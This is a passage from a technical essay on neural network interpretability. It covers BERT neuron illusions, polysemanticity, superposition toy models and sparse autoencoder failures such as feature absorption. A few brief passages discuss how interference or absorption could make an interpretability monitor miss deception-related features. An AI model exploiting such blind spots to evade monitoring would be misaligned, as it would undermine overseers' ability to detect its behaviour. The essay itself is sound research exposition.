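The illusion arises because the top sentences come from the edge of the data, and different collections have different edges. BERT places the four collections in largely separate regions, so a simple linear classifier can identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. BERT also places sentences with similar content near each other, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic.

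Suppose someone tries to learn what "north-east" means by listing the most north-easterly towns in France and Spain. The French towns are in Alsace and have German-sounding names, while the Spanish ones are in Catalonia. Each list has an obvious theme, but neither theme is what "north-east" means.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the top sentences with each sentence's nearest neighbours. The average overlap score was 0.026 for neurons and directions in which annotators had found a pattern, and 0.010 for the others. The difference was statistically clear overall, though both scores are low. Annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so they probably saw some patterns that weren't there.

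The same study found evidence that some directions do have a stable meaning. For each pair of a neuron and a common word, the team checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30% of pairs in any single collection and for 1.9% in all four. Chance would give about 1.7% in one collection and almost none in all four. A list of top examples is still a poor way to find these stable directions.

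The illusion differs from polysemanticity. InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron does respond to both cats and cars, whereas neuron 221 may not detect songs, dates or pockets at all, and its top sentences aren't enough to tell. More data helps, and so does looking at moderate activations. Olah and colleagues found that images that moderately activated InceptionV1's curve detectors showed imperfect curves, or curves at a slightly wrong angle, as expected if the detectors measured curvature. They still could not rule out a rare second kind of input.

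### Why neurons become polysemantic

The usual explanation is that the data contain more useful features than the layer has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* describes features as competing for this limited capacity, with each getting anywhere from none to all of a dimension. Olah and colleagues favoured an explanation of this kind because InceptionV1 first builds a clean car detector and only afterwards mixes cars with dogs, which would be odd if the network couldn't distinguish the two.

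Lecomte et al. show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A network starts with random weights, so each feature happens to match one neuron slightly better than the rest. In their toy model, training strengthens the best match and weakens the others until a single neuron represents the feature. If one neuron is the best match for both dogs and aeroplanes, it can end up representing both.

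With n features and m neurons, two given features share a best-matching neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of these collisions is n(n−1)/(2m). For 256 features and 4,096 neurons that is about eight, even though there are 16 neurons for every feature. Roughly half of the collisions last through training. If dogs and aeroplanes both push the shared neuron's activation up, the network confuses them and training separates them. But if dogs push it up and aeroplanes push it down, a ReLU at the output removes the error, which leaves no training signal to separate them.

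This result depends on the assumption that no two features occur in the same input. In a picture of a dog beside an aeroplane, the two features would push the neuron's activation equally in opposite directions and cancel out, so training would favour separating them. The assumption is reasonable for features that rarely occur together, but it means the toy model shows only that a neuron can come to respond to unrelated features by accident, not how often this happens in large networks.

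Random initialisation probably doesn't fully explain why neurons respond to several unrelated features. If it did, separately trained networks should mix different features. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that patterns of interference between unrelated features in two small language models carried over to larger models from other families. This suggests a cause the models share, perhaps in their training data.

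The remedy depends on the cause. If a layer has too few neurons for its features, researchers could widen it or look for overlapping directions. Widening would also make it rarer for features to share a neuron by chance, but eliminating such overlaps takes many spare neurons. If the features are merely rotated away from the neurons, researchers only have to find the right directions, without changing the layer. As Shi and colleagues note, a neuron's mixed responses don't reveal which of these causes produced them.

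Researchers can also train networks to be less polysemantic. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The parts of these models that carried out simple tasks often contained neurons that matched natural concepts. The models were also less capable. This fits the idea that mixing features helps performance, but removing most of a network's weights would probably make it less capable anyway.

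### What polysemanticity rules out

Polysemantic neurons show that the neuron isn't always the unit of meaning, though some neurons may still have a single meaning. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers of language models tended to mix many features, while middle layers had some neurons dedicated to high-level features.

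Polysemanticity also makes the connections between neurons harder to understand. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and researchers can't examine these separately.

None of the five claims in the readability assumption mentions neurons, so each could still be true of some other unit. The most popular candidate is the direction, but researchers have proposed others. *PURE* (2024) splits a polysemantic neuron according to the earlier parts of the network that drive it, so that one neuron counts as several units. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) argues for assigning concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation rather than to whole neurons. As evidence, it reports an overlap of more than 60% between the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that responded most to one class of film review and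 the 30% that responded most to another. The overlap probably overstates the problem, because a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be in both groups without being polysemantic.

A new unit of analysis needs its own evidence, and some of the evidence against neurons also counts against directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the illusion as often in random directions as in neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) adds that when a layer holds more features than dimensions, the directions overlap, so some will respond to several features. Learned directions can do this too. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows in a toy model that a sparse autoencoder can merge concepts that often occur together into one latent, an entry in its learned list, because this lets it reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer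 active entries. If researchers responded to every such failure by proposing another unit, they would face the gap in Kant's account, which has no rule for when to stop searching.

### The case for neurons as units

By the mid-2020s, many researchers had stopped using neurons to trace a model's computations and were using sparse autoencoders instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they abandoned neurons too early. The team, from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does/do".

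They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set the others to their average activations. If the model's preference for the right verb stays about as strong, the neurons they kept are sufficient. They also set only the high-scoring neurons to their averages, to check that the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, which is similar to the number of sparse autoencoder latents needed.

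Earlier comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders partly because of where researchers measured. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons, and the model then mixes their activations into a shorter output vector. Earlier work treated the entries of that vector as the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing, where a separate nonlinear function acts on each one, and needed about 100 times fewer units. The choice of where to measure also limits what one can conclude from neuron 221, because Bolukbasi and colleagues took it from the output of BERT's final layer, after the mixing, where there is less reason to expect single entries to mean anything.

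The team also traced how a chat-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions they tried.

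These experiments show that intervening on single neurons can be effective, but not that the neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that helps to choose "does" over "do" may do something unrelated in other sentences. The 23 neurons in the Texas example were also selected because they had clear descriptions, and the other 234 were less clear or less relevant. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

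Arora and colleagues argue for starting with neurons mostly by comparing them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations and leaves an error that nobody can interpret, and its latents can be polysemantic too. Neurons are exact parts of the network and take no extra work to find. Arora and colleagues think it prudent to exhaust what neurons can explain until researchers know more about the true features. That is a good reason to include neurons in every comparison, whether or not they turn out to be units of meaning.

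### Whether a polysemantic network can represent its subject

Polysemanticity also matters to philosophers of science, who ask whether a network that predicts protein structures or the weather represents its subject the way a scientific model does. This is a different question from whether the network represents a property internally. A scientific model must let people learn about its subject by reasoning about the model, which philosophers call surrogative inference. For example, a linear model of crop yields has a number for the effect of rainfall, which a farmer can use to work out how a dry year would affect the crop.

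Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* attributes the sceptical argument to Florian Boge. People can reason from a model to its subject only if parts of the model stand for parts of the subject. A neural network seems to have no such parts, because its neurons tend to be polysemantic and its individual weights may mean nothing. On this argument, a network therefore can't serve as a scientific representation, however accurate its predictions are.

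Emily Sullivan replies that scientists use highly idealised toy models that barely resemble their subjects. These models represent their subjects because of how scientists interpret them, and she thinks the same holds for networks. Kieval agrees that interpretation matters but finds that scientists mostly don't interpret networks in this way. Scientists who use a toy model decide what its parts stand for, whereas those who use a network usually just read off its prediction. Kieval doubts that interpretability methods solve this problem, because showing that a network uses some information explains the network but doesn't necessarily give people a model they can use to reason about the network's subject.

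Kieval proposes building scientists' knowledge of the subject into the network's design. For example, AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, has components designed to make its estimated distances between amino acids obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Kieval calls this approach indirect characterization. Even if scientists can't tell what the network's neurons mean, the built-in constraints give them some reason to think it has learned real structure, and more reason than they would have with a general-purpose network trained without such constraints.

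The sceptical argument is weaker if neurons are the wrong parts to look at. If researchers found directions that each stood for one property of a protein, and checked them against real proteins, scientists could reason with those directions much as the farmer reasons with the effect of rainfall. Kieval's objection would then apply only to networks that nobody had interpreted in this way. Indirect characterization doesn't depend on finding such directions, so scientists can have grounds to trust a network's predictions without being able to read its features. But indirect characterization is less useful to someone who wants to know what a particular network has learned, because it doesn't show what the network's internal representations contain.

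## How a network stores more features than it has neurons

Even if most neurons in a layer mix several meanings, the layer may contain separate features, each with its own direction. But a layer of 4,096 neurons has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents far more people, places, topics and grammatical roles than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network fits in the extra features by letting their directions overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to inspect completely and found that this happens under certain conditions.

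### How many directions fit

The overlap of two directions of length 1 is how far one extends along the other. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a network stores five features in a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions. The features' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Directions two corners apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.81.

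If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the activations lie on direction 1. Projecting them onto the five directions in turn gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four numbers should be 0, because those features are absent. Researchers call these errors interference. A ReLU removes the two negative errors. Subtracting a small constant before the ReLU reduces the two positive ones, though it also lowers the correct value a little.

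If features 1 and 3 are both present, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The highest reading belongs to feature 2, which is absent. The pentagon therefore works only if its features rarely occur together. This is why superposition depends on features being sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

Overlaps between random directions shrink as the number of dimensions grows. The overlap of two random directions in m dimensions is a sum of m small products, about half of them positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The overlap's size is typically about 1/√m, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions that can have all their overlaps below a small fixed limit grows exponentially with m.

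The overlaps can't all vanish, however. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a classical result, the Welch bound. Among ν directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more, in either sign. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.0153. For a million directions it is 0.0156, so once a space is crowded, adding more directions hardly raises the minimum.

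Small overlaps can still add up. Suppose a safety team monitors one direction in a 4,096-dimensional layer while 100 unrelated features are active with strength 1. Each feature shifts the reading by about 1/64, up or down at random, so together they shift a reading that should be 0 by about √100/64 ≈ 0.16.

For the same reason, an exponential number of directions doesn't mean an exponential number of usable features. If every feature is active with the same fixed probability p, adding features means that more are active at once, which increases interference. Elhage and colleagues use a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero signal from a few measurements, which implies that the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to m. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit is 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per dimension, or about 22 if each feature is active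 in 1% of inputs and 145 if it is active in 0.1%.

### The toy model

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of numbers and then tries to restore it. Each input x is a list of n numbers, which stand for the strengths of n features. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network turns the list into a shorter one with m numbers,

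h = Wx,

and computes its output from h alone:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional space. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the network reads each feature along the direction it used to store it. For a single feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ).

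The first term inside the brackets is the feature itself, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference from all other features, and bᵢ is a constant, the bias. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the researchers chose for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

As a control, the team trained the same network without the ReLU. It kept the m most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. Without a ReLU, interference of either sign causes an error, and the benefit of storing an extra feature never outweighs that error. With a ReLU, negative interference on an absent feature causes no error as long as only one feature is active.

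### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, can be worked out by hand. Suppose both features are equally important and each is active with probability p, independently of the other. When a feature is active, its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

One strategy is to share the dimension. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). In the toy model's notation, W = (1, −1) and b = 0.

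- If neither feature is active, h is 0 and both readings are correct.
- If only one is active, both readings are correct again. For example, x₂ = 0.7 gives h = −0.7, and the readings are 0 and 0.7.
- If both are active, both readings are wrong. With x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, h is 0.3 and the readings are 0.3 and 0. Each is 0.4 too low, so the squared errors add up to 2 × 0.4² = 0.32.

When both features are active, each reading is always too low by the smaller of the two strengths. Call it M, so that the total error is 2M². M exceeds a value t only if both strengths do, which has probability (1 − t)², so M has the density 2(1 − t). The average of M² is therefore

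∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 2/4 = 1/6,

and the average error is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected error of sharing is p²/3.

The other strategy is to store the first feature perfectly and drop the second. The best constant guess for the dropped feature is its mean, p/2, which makes the expected squared error equal to the feature's variance. When the feature is active, its strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has a mean square of 1/3, so the variance is p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

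Sharing is better when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4.

Dividing by p and multiplying by 12 gives 4p < 4 − 3p, so sharing produces a smaller expected error when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, the expected errors are 0.0033 for sharing and 0.0308 for dropping a feature, roughly a ninefold difference. At p = 0.01, the error from dropping a feature is about 99 times larger. The gap widens as features get rarer because sharing causes an error only when two features are active together, so its expected error falls in proportion to p², while the error from dropping a feature falls roughly in proportion to p.

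*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) generalizes this comparison to networks of any size. If features are independent and rare, adding one more feature opposite an existing one always reduces the error, so keeping only perpendicular features is never the best arrangement.

The threshold of 4/7 comes from comparing only these two strategies. In a comment on the original paper, Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the two-feature model without biases and found another strategy for common, important features, storing roughly their sum. If the network stores the sum and estimates each feature as half of it, the expected error is p/3 − p²/4, the same as when it drops a feature with the help of a bias, so the threshold doesn't change. But training can adjust the weights more finely, so a trained network may switch strategies at a somewhat different value.

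### What training produces

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions to store five features of different importance. When every feature was active in every input, the network stored the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

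The team returned to two features and one dimension to see how sharply these arrangements change. They varied how often the features occurred and how important the second one was, and trained ten networks for each setting. Each strategy has its own expected error, and the best strategy changes where two error curves cross. At that point the best weights jump, for example from (1, 0) to (1, −1). The team compares this to a phase change, like ice melting, but McGrath's exact solution shows that some of the changes are gradual.

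Guo and colleagues studied the change in a much larger version, with 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. When the hidden space was narrow, the network stored one group of features well and dropped the rest almost completely, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the team widened the space, the stored group grew gradually until it included every feature. The width needed to store everything is about a constant times E ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. Here E ln(n/E) is 50 × ln 200, or about 265. When some features occurred more often than others, the rarest joined the stored group last.

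The most surprising result was the regular geometry. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1. In a pair of opposites, each scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon, each scores 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5. The scores could have landed anywhere between 0 and 1, but they clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 and 2/5. When features are equally important and rarely active together, the network has to solve much the same problem as electrons that repel one another on a sphere, and the solutions are often regular shapes.

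This is a kind of order, but it doesn't make features readable, since the corners of a pentagon may stand for five unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the geometry is partly a peculiarity of the toy model. In a smaller experiment with a pentagon, they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. The network dropped that feature and arranged the other four as two pairs of opposites.

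Superposition also made the networks easier to fool. Other features interfere slightly with the reading of any one feature, so an attacker can change that reading by adding a little of each. Vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. The team is reluctant to conclude that superposition explains similar weaknesses in real networks, for which there are other good explanations.

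### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same photographs, while a word is seldom both German and French. In the two-feature example, sharing causes an error only when both features are active, so its expected error is q/3, where q is the probability that they occur together. For independent features q = p², but q can be anything from 0 to p. At p = 0.1, the strategies compare as follows:

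| Strategy | Never together | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the difference | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.0333 |
| Store one, guess the other's mean | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| Store the sum, read half for each | 0.0333 | 0.0308 | 0.0083 |

Features that exclude each other can share a dimension without interfering, while features that always occur together are best merged. Elhage and colleagues observed both in trained networks. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. Those that always occurred together ended up perpendicular if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. When space was very tight, the network stored only their combination, and no method of interpretation can then recover the features separately from its activations.

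In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with correlations from real text. They divided Wikipedia articles into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each. They then trained a network like the toy model to compress and restore these records. Each word's presence was a known feature, so they could check exactly how the network stored it.

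In this network, interference was often useful. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so a direction for "December" that overlaps with the one for "Christmas" helps the network restore both. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the twelve months lay in order around a circle. The same circle appeared when the team analysed the word records without a network, so it came from the way people write about seasons. The clusters were clearest when the hidden space was small, or when training penalised large weights. Keeping d features apart takes about d directions of full length, but if the features vary together in only a few ways, a network can restore them from far fewer directions, with smaller weights.

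This is a reason not to treat interference as mere noise that hides the true features. If "December" partly activates "Christmas", the overlap may be an error or may reflect knowledge about December, and an observer can't tell which from the geometry alone.

Correlations between features also reduce the role of chance in how a network arranges them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares how ten separately trained toy networks arranged the same features. When the features were uncorrelated, the correlation between two networks' patterns of overlap was 0.17 or 0.18. When all the features were correlated in a shared pattern, it was between 0.80 and 0.92, depending on the size of the network.

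### Computing with overlapping features

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can calculate with features while they are in superposition, or must separate them first. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 numbers. The obvious method uses two neurons per number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle only 20 numbers. When most of the numbers were zero, the network approximated the absolute values of more than 20, and its neurons became polysemantic.

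*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies combinations of features. In its task, each of m features is either present (1) or absent (0), and only a few are present at once. The network has to determine, for every pair of features, whether both are present. One neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so with one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

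Hänni and colleagues' construction needs far fewer neurons when m is large. Each neuron receives a random selection of features and becomes active if at least two of them are present. To check whether two particular features are both present, a later layer averages all the neurons that receive both. If they are, all of these neurons are active. Otherwise, other features may activate a few of them, but the average stays close to 0. Hänni and colleagues prove that about m^(2/3) neurons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the inputs themselves overlap.

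Those logarithmic factors can be very large. For inputs that don't overlap, the proof uses a number of neurons proportional to (log m)⁸. With natural logarithms, that is about 5 million for 1,000 features, ten times as many as using one neuron for each pair of features, before counting the constants and the permitted error. The result therefore shows what is possible in very large networks but provides little information about small ones.

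Hänni and colleagues also prove that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, then for any pair of features, some weighted sum of its neurons indicates approximately whether both are present. So a probe for "French and about cooking" could succeed even on an untrained layer, where nothing uses that combination.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the same task with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons. Every neuron in the trained networks received all 100 inputs, unlike in the construction of Hänni and colleagues, where each neuron receives only a few features. Each weight was close to one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, apparently chosen at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their weights for those inputs. The network adds the outputs of the two groups in which the weights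 match, subtracts those of the two in which they differ, and rescales the result. The interference from other inputs mostly averages out.

Every neuron in this network contributed to every answer. The same happened when Newgas provided enough neurons for each pair to have its own. He could still explain the whole network in a few lines, but only because he knew the task and could group the neurons around two chosen inputs. Someone who studied single neurons would have found only random-looking mixtures.

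Computation limits how far superposition can go. Newgas cites *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) for an exponential gap between storing features and computing with them. The number of neurons needed to store features can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of features, whereas computing pairwise combinations takes far more neurons. Estimates of how many directions fit into a layer therefore overstate how many features the network can compute with.

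### What the toy model cannot show

Elhage and colleagues specified the features by hand, generating each input as a list of separate, mostly zero numbers and training the network to reproduce that list. The experiment shows that if the data consist of many sparse features, and a network does better by distinguishing them, then ordinary training can store them in overlapping directions. It doesn't show that language or photographs consist of such features, or that a network trained on them contains any.

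The same applies to the later toy models. Hänni and colleagues assume features that are strictly present or absent. Guo and colleagues say their work rests entirely on the hypothesis that each feature has a direction. Prieto and colleagues use real text but decided in advance that the features were words. If a network's activity consisted of dense patterns with no natural parts, none of these experiments would reveal it, because none allows for that possibility.

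Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of hidden features, because they can have other causes. Even a dense pattern without separate parts could produce neurons that respond to unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues make the inference cautiously. In their model, rarer features lead to more polysemantic neurons. Consistent with this, they note that InceptionV1 has more of these neurons in its later layers, which detect more specific and therefore rarer things.

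Elhage and colleagues also suggest that real networks are "noisily simulating" larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. The larger network exists in the toy model, where it is the list of inputs, but is a conjecture for a language model. Superposition can therefore be used to defend the readability assumption, because it explains how ordered features could underlie disorderly neurons, but it is not evidence that they do.

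### Evidence from language models

Bereska and Gavves observe that research on superposition has mostly used simplified models. Liu and colleagues, however, compared a toy model with language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, which had between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters.

In weak superposition, the network stores only the most frequent features, so its error depends on how common the dropped ones are. In strong superposition, it stores all of them, and its error comes from interference between them. The squared overlaps between features shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width, so doubling the width should halve this error, whatever the exact feature frequencies, provided they aren't too uneven.

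Liu and colleagues then looked at the last layer of each language model, which has one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word that the model can output). A typical model has more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The part of the prediction error that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent, close to the predicted 1/m.

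The overlap result is solid but limited. More than 50,000 vectors can't all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap was certain. Random vectors would also have squared overlaps that shrink as 1/m, so the trend doesn't show that training arranged the tokens in any special way. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues treat tokens as the features. Engineers fixed the list of tokens before training, much as Elhage and colleagues fixed their list of inputs. The result shows that language models can work with more known items than they have dimensions, but not whether they also store thousands of features that nobody has listed, such as sarcasm or an intention to deceive.

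In principle, we could learn more from the result about prediction error, because it concerns the whole model. But the layers before the last one also cause errors, and the exponent is near 1 only if those errors shrink at a similar rate, which Liu and colleagues consider plausible but haven't shown. They also mention a rival explanation, in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent noise. Averaging over more parts then reduces the error as 1/m, without any superposition. They think this explanation applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires.

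Guo and colleagues point to another sign in work by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a language model. Below a certain width, the imitators' error stopped falling. This critical width followed the same formula, E ln(n/E), that governs when the toy model starts to drop features. Guo and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to allow further tests. These would need a control, because a sparse autoencoder describes any activations as a sum of separate directions, even if the network didn't form them that way.

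## Whether there is one correct list of features

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find overlapping directions in a layer. An SAE always produces a list of candidate features. The uniqueness claim holds only if one list is correct and researchers have some way to recognise it.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network with two steps. The encoder turns a layer's activations h into a longer list of numbers z, one for each latent:

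z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the latents:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. Apart from the constant b_dec, the result ĥ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, record the activations, and train the SAE to reduce

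L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. They keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking z.

The two terms conflict. Suppose the activations extend a distance s along one latent's direction only. An exact reconstruction requires z = s, but the loss (s − z)² + λz is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent is 0.9 when s = 1 and zero when s is below 0.1. A higher λ therefore gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. A later design, the TopK SAE, replaces the penalty by keeping only the k largest latents for each input and setting the rest to zero, so researchers choose k instead of λ.

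In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on a single-layer language model. They found latents for DNA sequences, legal terms and base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. According to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the Anthropic team conjectured that a large enough SAE might identify a network's "true features". But in a larger SAE, the base64 latent had split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Their larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

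### Two colours and two shapes

The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to a different list from the one the network uses. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles, and stores each attribute along its own direction:

- red = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- blue = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- square = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- circle = (0, 0, 0, 1)

A red square produces the activations (1, 0, 1, 0). An SAE with four latents could learn the four attributes and rebuild the red square from "red" and "square", each with a coefficient of 1, for a total of 2. It could instead learn the four combinations. The direction for "red square" would then be (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), which has length 1, and a single coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, would rebuild the same activations.

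Both lists have four entries and reconstruct all four objects perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty determines which one training favours. The penalty is 2λ for the attributes and 1.41λ for the combinations, so training favours the combinations, even though this network was built to store attributes. Leask and colleagues describe a version with three colours and three shapes, in which the combinations need nine latents, the attributes need only six, and the combinations appear only in a larger SAE.

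The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about language in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if people examine it before a certain future date and it is green, or if they don't examine it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the two words fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

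The same holds for the shapes. We can define "red square" as "red and square", but we can also define "red" as "red square or red circle". Kant's rule to look for common kinds gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, because both supply common kinds. Goodman's own answer was to rely on words that people have often used in past predictions. This is a reason to prefer "green", but it is based on how people have used the word, not on the emeralds themselves.

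New inputs can sometimes show that one list of features is better than another. Suppose the training data contain no blue squares, and the SAE learns the other three combinations. The list of attributes can still represent a blue square. The list of combinations could do so only as a blue circle plus a red square minus a red circle, but latents can't be negative. The closest it can get is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is equally red and blue, and equally round and square. So researchers who test an SAE on unfamiliar inputs may find that its list is worse than it looked. But if all four objects occur in training, both lists represent all of them without error.

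### Latents with hidden exceptions

An SAE latent can have an exception as arbitrary as the date in "grue". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They trained a probe for each letter and found the latent closest to each probe. In one SAE, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" activated on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short" and the probe could detect the S from the activations.

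A different latent, which responded to forms of the word "short", supplied the S direction instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the probe's S direction as the main latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. The drop disappeared if the team first removed the S component from the latent's direction.

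Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they reproduced it in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with a more general one, present in 25%. The SAE merged the general direction into the specific latent and kept the general latent inactive whenever the specific one was active. Separate latents would give an average total coefficient of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 for the two features. Absorption reduces it to 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, with equally good reconstruction.

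Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. One of the Gemma SAEs had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to recognise and can be useful. Absorption is worse because the obvious description of a latent is false in cases nobody has listed. A latent that seemed to track deception could fail to activate on a particular kind of deception solely because of sparsity.

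The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it includes only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. But spelling is an extreme case, because the word "short" always begins with S. Absorption may be rarer for a feature such as an ironic tone, because there may be no specific feature that always implies it.

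### Longer and shorter lists

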